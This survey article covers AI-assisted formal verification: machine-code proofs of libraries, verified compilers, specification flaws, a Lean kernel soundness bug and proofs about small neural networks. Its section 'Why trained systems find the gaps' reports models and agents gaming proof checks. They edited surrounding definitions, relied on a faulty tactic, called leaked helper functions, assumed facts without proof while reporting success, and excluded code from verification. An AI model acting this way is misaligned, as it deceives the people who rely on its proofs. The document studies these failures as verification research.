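A proof can get stuck because the program has a bug, or because the goal is true but needs an invariant that the model hasn't found, as happened to Sonnet 4.5 on many of the tasks from Anvil Controller. Claude has to work out whether to look for a better proof or for an input that crashes the program. The open goal helps with both, since it describes what such an input would have to look like.

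Claude patched bugs it found, so some of the proofs may be about repaired code and not the version users had installed. It also failed to prove some of its targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, along with the proofs for code that needed no changes.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

Claude's proofs are about the compiled program, whereas the original seL4 proof was about C source code. The program is compiled to instructions for RISC-V, a processor design with a small, simple instruction set.

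A proof about C source needs a formal model of C, which is complicated and leaves the effects of many errors undefined, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes made by the compiler. The security company Zellic chose to verify machine code for similar reasons (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Machine code is simpler to model, the proof covers errors introduced by the compiler, and the same method works for programs written in many languages. According to OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, the main advantage is that nobody has to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification.

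The disadvantage is that the proofs become enormous. Machine code has registers and memory addresses instead of named variables and arrays, so Claude has to prove many things that are obvious in the source, for example that two variables don't overlap in memory.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET, an average of roughly 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the project, which presumably counts more than these proofs. For one entry point in cJSON, a small JSON library, Claude needed about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C. This is about 70 times the ratio for seL4.

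The ratio looks less extreme when measured against machine code. By OpenNET's figures, a binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. These binaries also contain their own copies of the C library functions they use, which the proofs have to cover too.

seL4's developers also proved something much stronger, that the kernel meets a full specification of its behaviour. The lower cost of Claude's proofs therefore reflects an easier kind of theorem as well as a cheaper way of proving it.

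Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because Rocq's kernel checks them. Their length could still be a problem when the binary changes, because Claude would then have to repair the proof. Each theorem is about one particular binary, and a new version of the library, or even a new compiler, can produce different instructions at different addresses.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not caught. One of them, CVE-2026-56132, is in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It lets certain inputs cause a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take control of a program.

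Language models also find many bugs just by reading code, so the number of bugs found doesn't alone show how much the proofs helped. A test with seven planted bugs is more informative. The proof attempt found all seven, while fuzzing found two.

Logic guarantees part of this result. If a bug can crash the program on an input below 64 MB, the theorem is false, and a sound kernel will not accept a proof of it. At worst, Claude gets stuck without finding out why. The test suggests that Claude usually finds the reason, although seven bugs are too few to estimate how often. With more time, fuzzing might also have found more than two of the seven.

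### What the theorems leave out

The theorems are about a model of a RISC-V machine that runs Linux and has a fixed amount of memory. The modeled program has a single thread and is statically linked, with all its code in one file. Most real programs load shared libraries when they start (dynamic linking), and many run several threads that can interfere with each other's data. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the remaining risks.

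Each proof also covers only the code its entry point calls. If the entry point is a fuzz test that calls a library's parser but never the function that writes files, that function could crash on every input and the theorem would still be true.

Even within these limits, not crashing is a weak property. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs like this, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A no-crash proof will catch such a bug only if the bug leads to a crash or memory error, or if the code contains an assertion that checks the rule.

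Proving more than the absence of crashes requires someone to specify what the software should do. OpenNET describes two such proofs from Anthropic. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. The proof was feasible partly because a precise definition already existed.

The second case was an interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust and verified with Verus. Python has no precise written definition. In practice, CPython, the standard interpreter, defines how the language behaves, so the project also compared the new interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving about 850 differences, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

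In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. So far 4,071 functions have passed a review by a second agent, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

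This method can prove much richer properties than not crashing, but only tests check that the copy matches the original. If the two differ on an untested input, a theorem about the copy may not hold for Python. The no-crash proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled program, but they still depend on the model of the processor.

Agents have also proved stronger properties of machine code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove secrecy and authentication properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. The proofs are about its code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. They run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that readers have to trust. The agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own, but people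 guided the one that wrote the specifications.

### How far this is from an ordinary PC

Few people run these libraries in the form that Claude verified. Leip, quoting Anthropic, notes that most use x86 or Arm processors and link the libraries dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Claude's proofs use musl, a simpler C library.

Zellic's project aims to close part of this gap. It began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had produced what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. The proof is written in Lean and follows the program from the moment Linux starts it, through memory allocation, input and output, to its exit.

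Much of the difficulty comes from code that the programmer never sees. Before reaching `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. One function it calls on the way is `strcmp`, which compares two strings.

| Version of `strcmp` | Instructions | Jumps | Return points |
|---|---|---|---|
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
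| glibc on Zellic's x86 processor | 316 | 45 | 12 |

The glibc version is so long because its developers optimized it by hand for processors that can work on many bytes at once. glibc also has versions for other processors and picks one when the program starts.

Zellic's theorem therefore assumes the exact processor of its test machine. It also assumes that Linux grants all the program's memory requests and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Under these and a few other conditions, every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. The program may still crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can output then.

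This falls far short of 239 entry points and, like Claude's proofs, covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs. But the next x86 proof should be easier, because Zellic has already built the model and other programs that use glibc run much of the same start-up code.

### Verified compilers in days and weeks

A verified compiler offers another way to get guarantees about machine code. Developers can prove things about the source, and the compiler's own proof carries them over to the compiled program. The best-known one is CompCert, a C compiler written and verified in Rocq. Its first version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years. The main theorem is roughly that

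if CompCert compiles program p to assembly code a, then everything a observably does is something that p allows

The theorem makes an exception for undefined behaviour. If the C program reads past the end of an array, for example, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what happens from then on, so a verified compiler doesn't remove the need to prove that the source is free of memory errors. The theorem also covers only the steps between parsing the C file and running the assembler and linker to produce the binary, whereas a proof about the binary doesn't depend on any of these tools.

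*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directing many coding agents moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The source modules had grown to 149,038 lines by then. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list without adding any axioms to Lean's standard three.

Comparing six weeks with three person-years overstates the gain. CompCert's designers had to invent the compiler, find theorem statements that fit together and work out how to prove them, while the agents could read all of that in the Rocq files. The port was still hard because the two provers differ in tactics, libraries and parts of their logic, so the agents could not simply translate the proofs.

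The expert also stayed busy, with 1,071 human interactions by Wang and colleagues' count, or about 25 a day. Of these, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination and only three gave technical direction, so the expert's job had become closer to managing a team than to proving theorems.

The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements into Lean and left most of the proofs for later. When other agents compared the result with the Rocq original, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which can be proved in one step. The files had still built in Lean without errors. If this check had come later, the project could have counted more than a thousand empty theorems as proved, and other agents might have built on them.

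There is also no proof that the Lean version matches the Rocq one. Wang and colleagues rely instead on repeated audits and on tests in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs.

They then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each version of the compiler to make the compiled programs run faster while keeping the correctness theorem intact. Programs compiled by the improved Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled by the original CompCert, and programs compiled by the improved Rocq version took 2.3% less. There was only one attempt in each prover and the two compilers already differed at the start, so this isn't good evidence that Lean suits agents better. The experiment is more useful for showing that an agent can change a large verified program and repair its proofs within a day. This kind of maintenance has usually been laborious for human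 experts, and the no-crash proofs will need a lot of it to cover new versions of the libraries.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a smaller project in which Claude wrote a new proof instead of porting an old one. CertiCoq is a compiler for Rocq's programming language. One of its stages converts programs to administrative normal form (ANF), which names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let a be g(x), and let b be f(a)". Claude's task was to prove that this stage doesn't change what a program computes.

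The proof must cover programs of any size, so it uses induction on how the program runs. Suppose the program first computes e₁ and then uses the result in e₂. In the compiled program, more code follows each part, so the theorem states that the compiled code for an expression is correct whatever code comes after it. Here, the code for e₁ is followed by the code for e₂ and then the rest of the program. Induction gives correctness for e₁ and e₂ separately, and combining the two results proves the case.

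Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq, and the commits to the project's repository span about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to write the 5,300-line proof of a closely related stage. Claude had that proof as a template, so the times aren't directly comparable. But an expert had tried to write the ANF proof by hand and put it aside because it was too complex and time was short.

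People chose the older proof that served as the template, gave high-level guidance, reviewed the results and occasionally explained a step in ordinary language, but they wrote none of the Rocq for the new proof. Claude proved with a counterexample that the older proof's method for programs that run forever doesn't carry over to ANF. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

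## Errors that checked proofs miss

A proof can pass the checker and still mislead people. The specification may omit an important property or differ from what its author intended, or the checker may have a bug. These errors matter more when AI systems write the proofs, because a model rewarded for passing the check can learn to exploit them.

### Properties that nobody specified

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption routines and a messaging client. AI agents wrote almost all of it in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada for high-integrity software. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, turns a program and its specification into proof obligations, which resemble goals in an interactive prover, and sends them to automatic solvers. The agents wrote Isabelle proofs for the few that the solvers could not prove. In the end,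 all 49,280 obligations had proofs.

The software still contained serious defects. One was in the agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The code always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. The official test data revealed the mistake only for the larger versions.

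Another defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two lines below show how the standard derives each key and what the agent wrote.

```
standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the key exchange, and X is a letter that differs from key to key. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, the opening handshake worked because it doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would probably have communicated successfully, since both would have contained the same error.

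For both FrodoKEM and SSH, the agents had proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array, which is much like the guarantee that Claude's proofs give for the 123 libraries. No formal specification defined what the encoder or the key derivation should compute, so the proofs could not catch a wrong result there. Philipp nevertheless calls the FrodoKEM defect a correct proof of a wrong specification. The agents did prove that some simpler routines, including the hash functions and the AES cipher, compute the right result.

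A complete description of a routine's output would still leave out its timing. If the routine takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, an attacker who measures the time may be able to work out the key. Philipp used two tools that look for such differences and made the agent repeat its work until the code passed. These tools are tests, so a leak they don't trigger could remain.

Test data and independent software caught what the proofs missed, and Philipp recommends using them alongside proof. If standards bodies also published their standards as formal specifications, the swapped fields in SSH would result in a goal that nobody could prove. Philipp also suggests having several agents implement the same standard independently and comparing the results. This is now practical, since FrodoKEM took about six hours of human supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer.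 However, agents trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

### Statements that mean something else

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example of a specification error. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. The following Lean statement looks like the same theorem:

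```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, so the statement that no a, b and c in ℕ satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, and anyone who tried would soon find the error.

Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) constructed one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version requires the sum minus the even number to be zero, instead of requiring the two to be equal. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels that Karazoupis ran accepted the proof.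 Adding more kernels can't help, because the proof is a correct proof of a misleading statement.

Buzzard recommends first asking whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His other three questions, listed in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, are whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. The website applied all four checks to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 sentences on the site overstated what the files prove.

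The same problem occurs in research papers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

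Checking a statement can take a lot of work when it depends on new definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully, and considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list, since a wrong entry would usually make the theorem false. A proof is much weaker evidence when a wrong definition could make the statement easier to prove.

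A Lean proof may also use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a difference in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. If the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem, the theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument for it.

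### An audit of 161 specifications

Specifications for ordinary programs get less attention than famous theorems, which mathematicians tend to examine closely. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that half of the specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were wrong. CLEVER is one of the three benchmarks on which Li and colleagues tested Goedel-Code-Prover. Each of its 161 tasks has an English description of a small program and a human-written reference specification in Lean.

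Sosso and colleagues gave the tasks to three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it couldn't, it had to report whether one of the specifications was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the description, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results and sent the findings to CLEVER's developers, who accepted all of them.

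The audit found flaws in 80 of the 161 references. Five of those 80 have two kinds of flaw, so the numbers below add up to 85.

| Kind of flaw | References |
|---|---|
| "A and B" instead of "if A, then B" | 15 |
| Missing brackets, so that Lean groups the conditions wrongly | 12 |
| A requirement on all inputs that some inputs cannot meet | 7 |
| Other traps in Lean, such as subtraction that stops at zero | 16 |
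| Wrong meaning | 21 |
| Missing or excessive constraints | 10 |
| Missing edge case | 4 |

As an example of the first kind, suppose a program should return the square root of any non-negative input. The specification "the input is not negative and the output is its square root" is false for the input −1, whatever the program returns. No program can meet it, so the proof cannot be completed.

As with Fermat and Goldbach, the flaws that weaken a specification are harder to notice. Claude proved programs correct for 13 of the 17 flawed tasks in this group, but for only 21 of the other 64 (one of which has a faulty helper function rather than a faulty reference). Comparing two specifications exposed many more flaws than trying to prove programs correct. Random testing with Goedel-Code-Prover's quickcheck found fewer still, producing counterexamples for only 10 CLEVER tasks.

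But the comparison has a loophole of its own. CLEVER counts specifications P and Q as equivalent if

for every program f: (P holds for f on all inputs) ⇔ (Q holds for f on all inputs)

If no program can meet specification P and none can meet Q, then "f meets P if and only if f meets Q" is true for every program f, even if P is about sorting and Q is about prime numbers. Claude proved two equivalences in which no program could meet either specification. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, or requiring an example program for each specification that meets it.

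The flaws also made the agents look worse than they were. Under CLEVER's rules, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 tasks from description to verified program. When Claude could work from its own specifications, it completed 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. The second figure is less certain because it depends on the agent's judgement of which specifications were valid.

### Specifications generated from existing code

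If agents write thousands of programs, nobody can review every specification by hand. *lf-lean* (2026), by Theorem Labs, the start-up that worked with Anthropic on the library proofs, describes a partial solution. A program called a specification generator produces the specification for every task of a certain type, so people can review the generator once and then reuse it.

Theorem's generator handles translations from Rocq to Lean. It takes a piece of Rocq code and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. An agent writes the Lean version, and a tool imports it back into Rocq. The agent must then prove that the imported version is equivalent to the original.

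The hard part was defining "equivalent". Two data types count as equivalent if functions can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This test is too weak for theorem statements because it treats any two true statements as equivalent, so `True` would be a valid translation of "my compiler is correct". The agents that moved CompCert to Lean made this kind of mistake.

The generator therefore also requires the parts to correspond. If a Rocq type has the form F(A, B), its translation must have the form F′(A′, B′), where A′ is equivalent to A and B′ to B. F and F′ must also turn equivalent inputs into equivalent results. For example, the translation of "x = y" must be an equation between the translations of x and y.

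Theorem tested this on all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook. Agents translated 97% of them without help. A person translated six difficult statements in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the remaining 33, which depended on those six. Theorem estimates that people would have taken 2.75 years to do the whole job, but it based this on typical rates in other projects, not a direct comparison.

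The generator still has to be right. If the Rocq code assumes that the real numbers exist and lists their properties without defining them, an agent could define the real numbers in Lean as an empty set and keep the assumption that they aren't empty. It could then prove every translation correct from this contradiction, so Theorem added a check to prevent this.

This approach works for translating, optimizing or reorganizing code, where the old program defines what the new one should do. If the old program has a bug, the new one will have it too. A brand-new program has no old version to compare with, and neither does a requirement such as "the robot must not hurt anyone".

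### A false proof that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

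*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, traces the error to a missing check for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type that the user defines by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a tree could be a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because "tree" occurs inside another type, "list". The kernel replaces the nested part with a temporary type. If the nested type had a parameter that its values didn't use, this replacement removed the parameter, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows.

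The bug posed little danger to honest users. Lean checks these expressions before they reach the kernel, so an ordinary definition could not trigger it. An attacker needed a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix an hour after the report, and anyone who doubts an older proof can recheck it with the repaired kernel.

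The bug endangered any system that accepts proofs from untrusted sources. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it worked even through comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for such proofs. A different kernel bug, which they fixed six days earlier, could not get past comparator because it worked only from inside the kernel's process.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of a different bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed in a newer version. The proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel failed to check and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

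In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught an error that a prover's own kernel had missed, and compares them to a spare car on a trailer that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's account, published two days later, contains some evidence against this. An OpenAI system specialized in security had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these bugs were found by deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right that no checker had exposed a false proof that people believed.

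Lean has since added four more kernels, which users can run with a single command. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything this kernel accepts has a model in set theory, so the kernel can't accept a proof of False if the set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still break the kernel. To guard against this, Lean also includes a version in Rust, which is unlikely to be affected by the same compiler bug.

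The runtime is a weak point. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the zlib compression format in Lean. According to the passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found a buffer overflow in the C++ runtime, which the proofs assume is correct, but no memory errors in the application code. The runs also found an input that could stop the program because no specification ruled it out.

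### Why trained systems find the gaps

Training makes successful behaviour more common, whether or not the success is genuine. Suppose a model uses a trick in 1% of its attempts that always passes the check, while its honest attempts pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 10 pass through the trick and 50 through honest work. If the next version of the model imitates these successes in the same proportions, it will use the trick 17% of the time. The two versions after that will use it 80% and 99% of the time. This assumes that honest attempts don't improve, but they would have to improve very quickly to keep up.

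Gittis (2025) observed a similar case, in which a model in training reached 99.83% on MiniF2F with proofs that all relied on the same faulty tactic. Lean reported that no goals were left, but its kernel also reported an error. Requiring the kernel to accept each proof would have prevented this.

Other tricks do pass the kernel. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the model was rewarded if its proof compiled and the theorem's definition was unchanged. It could edit everything else in the file, and it learned to cheat by doing so, including by changing the surrounding definitions. Its proofs compiled for 97.9% of 1,024 training problems, compared with 69.8% at almost the same point in training under a repaired reward that checked proofs for such tricks.

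A model can also exploit a poor specification without tampering with the file. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write verified programs in the language Dafny. Some tasks accidentally included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it. The resulting programs met their specifications even though the model had not written the algorithm.

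Agents find such shortcuts during ordinary work too. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, it added a command that makes GNATprove assume a fact without proof, and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from verification instead. An automatic ban on such exclusions wouldn't work, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs them. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, Kimi sometimes added an extra assumption to the theorem it was supposed to prove. They responded with a program that compares the fixed parts of the file with the original and restores any that have changed.

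Comparator applies the same idea to Lean in general, and it also compares every definition that the statement uses. This works well if someone has written the whole statement in advance, but some problems ask the solver to supply part of it. An example in the *Comparator* documentation asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver must define an answer and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself and finish the proof in one step. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a separate check of the definition, by a person if necessary.

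## Proofs about small neural networks

A neural network is easy to write as a program. The code multiplies vectors by tables of numbers called weights, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats this for each layer. Someone could prove that this code never crashes, as Claude did for open-source libraries, or that it computes what the network's definition prescribes. But these proofs would hold both for a network that gives good advice and for one that gives dangerous advice, because the two can run on the same code with different weights. A proof about what a trained network does has to deal with its particular weights, which came from training and which nobody designed.

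A proof about a network's behaviour may not hold for the code that runs the network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often verify a network outside the software that runs it, and that the two versions can differ in details such as rounding. The TorchLean software lets users define, run and verify a network inside Lean, so that they can relate the theorem to the program.

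### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove properties of learned behaviour in a very simple setting. They trained a small transformer to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, which combines information from different positions, and no multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately in ordinary transformers. The team trained 151 such models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

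The theorem for each model has the form

the model outputs the largest number for at least a fraction b of all inputs

Each of the four positions can hold 64 different numbers, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on all of them and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and four numbers was the longest input for which it was feasible for the team. For a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a 1,000-token prompt, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits.

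Every proof in the paper combines a program that calculates a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a model therefore proves that the model's accuracy is at least the calculated number. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

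### Shorter proofs from the mechanism

To find shorter proofs, the team first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input is 3, 20, 21, 8, then 21 gets just over three quarters of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they get, so the model outputs 21. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

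One proof uses this structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in the last position and one other. For 3, 20, 21, 8, these include 3, 3, 21, 8 and 20, 20, 21, 8. If the model is right on all these simpler inputs, it must be right on the original too. This is roughly because the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The proof also reuses intermediate results, and it needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input.

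Still shorter proofs look at only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two, without the correction below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction tightens the bound a proof gets by taking the worst case of each part of a sum separately. Suppose a proof needs a lower bound for the sum of −y and y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The y cancels, so the sum is never below −0.1. Taking the worst cases separately gives −10 from the first expression (y = 10) and −0.1 from the second (y = 0), for a total of −10.1, even though y can't be 10 and 0 at the same time. The correction moves the part that depends only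 on y from the second expression into the first, where it cancels, and the bound becomes −0.1. To use the correction well, the team had to know which parts of the model vary with which inputs.

Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 inputs in doubt, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. It also doesn't identify those inputs. That hardly matters when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but a safety guarantee may have to rule out failures that happen once in a million inputs. The theorem can use a different score or give some inputs more weight, but a proof that loses several percentage points to worst-case assumptions can't establish a failure rate that low.

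### Why small errors add up

The team's explanation never matches a model exactly, and the proof has to allow for the difference. For example, one matrix determines how much attention each number gets. Its main pattern, more attention for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest causes only a small error. But this matrix is the product of four others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

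As a simpler example, suppose a model has 100 leftover errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 10 in size. But a proof that cannot show they are unrelated must allow for a total of 100.

A better explanation of a model leaves smaller errors, which allows a higher guarantee. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were generally higher for models in which the main attention pattern was more dominant. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this connection to judge competing explanations. Their networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of such networks, but neither explanation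 led to a useful guarantee. A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proof ran only three times as fast as trying every input, so its main value was as a test of the explanation.

In these studies, people had to devise the proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of features. The proof bounds the error of this description one layer at a time:

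error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error in this layer)

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after 30 layers is more than 10 million, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. The paper's main test case is a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The method gives meaningful bounds within single MLP layers of this model but none for the whole model.

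### Network verifiers

Other tools, called neural-network verifiers, can handle larger networks because they prove narrower statements. The user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and the verifier tries either to prove that the condition holds everywhere in the region or to find a counterexample.

The best verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. In bound propagation, the tool calculates a range for every value in the network, starting from the inputs. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with −x. The network adds the two outputs, and the user wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The tool then branches, splitting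 the region and bounding each part separately. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but on a large network they may still have to split the problem a huge number of times.

Most of the properties concern robustness. For an image x, a typical one is

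for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε, the network gives x′ the right label

This covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them are close to one image. The next image needs a new proof.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 verifiers in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. About two thirds of those it settled were by proof and the rest by counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

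| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition. The language models that Kim and Yun trained to write Lean proofs are about 50 times as large, and they are small by current standards. Size isn't the only obstacle, since transformers were much harder to verify even with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

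The properties in the last row of the table are closest to a safety guarantee, because they have to hold in every state the controller could encounter, within set limits. Proving them is feasible partly because the networks have only two to six inputs. Splitting each of six inputs into ten ranges gives a verifier a million cases to check, while splitting an image's 3,072 pixel values the same way would give it 10³⁰⁷².

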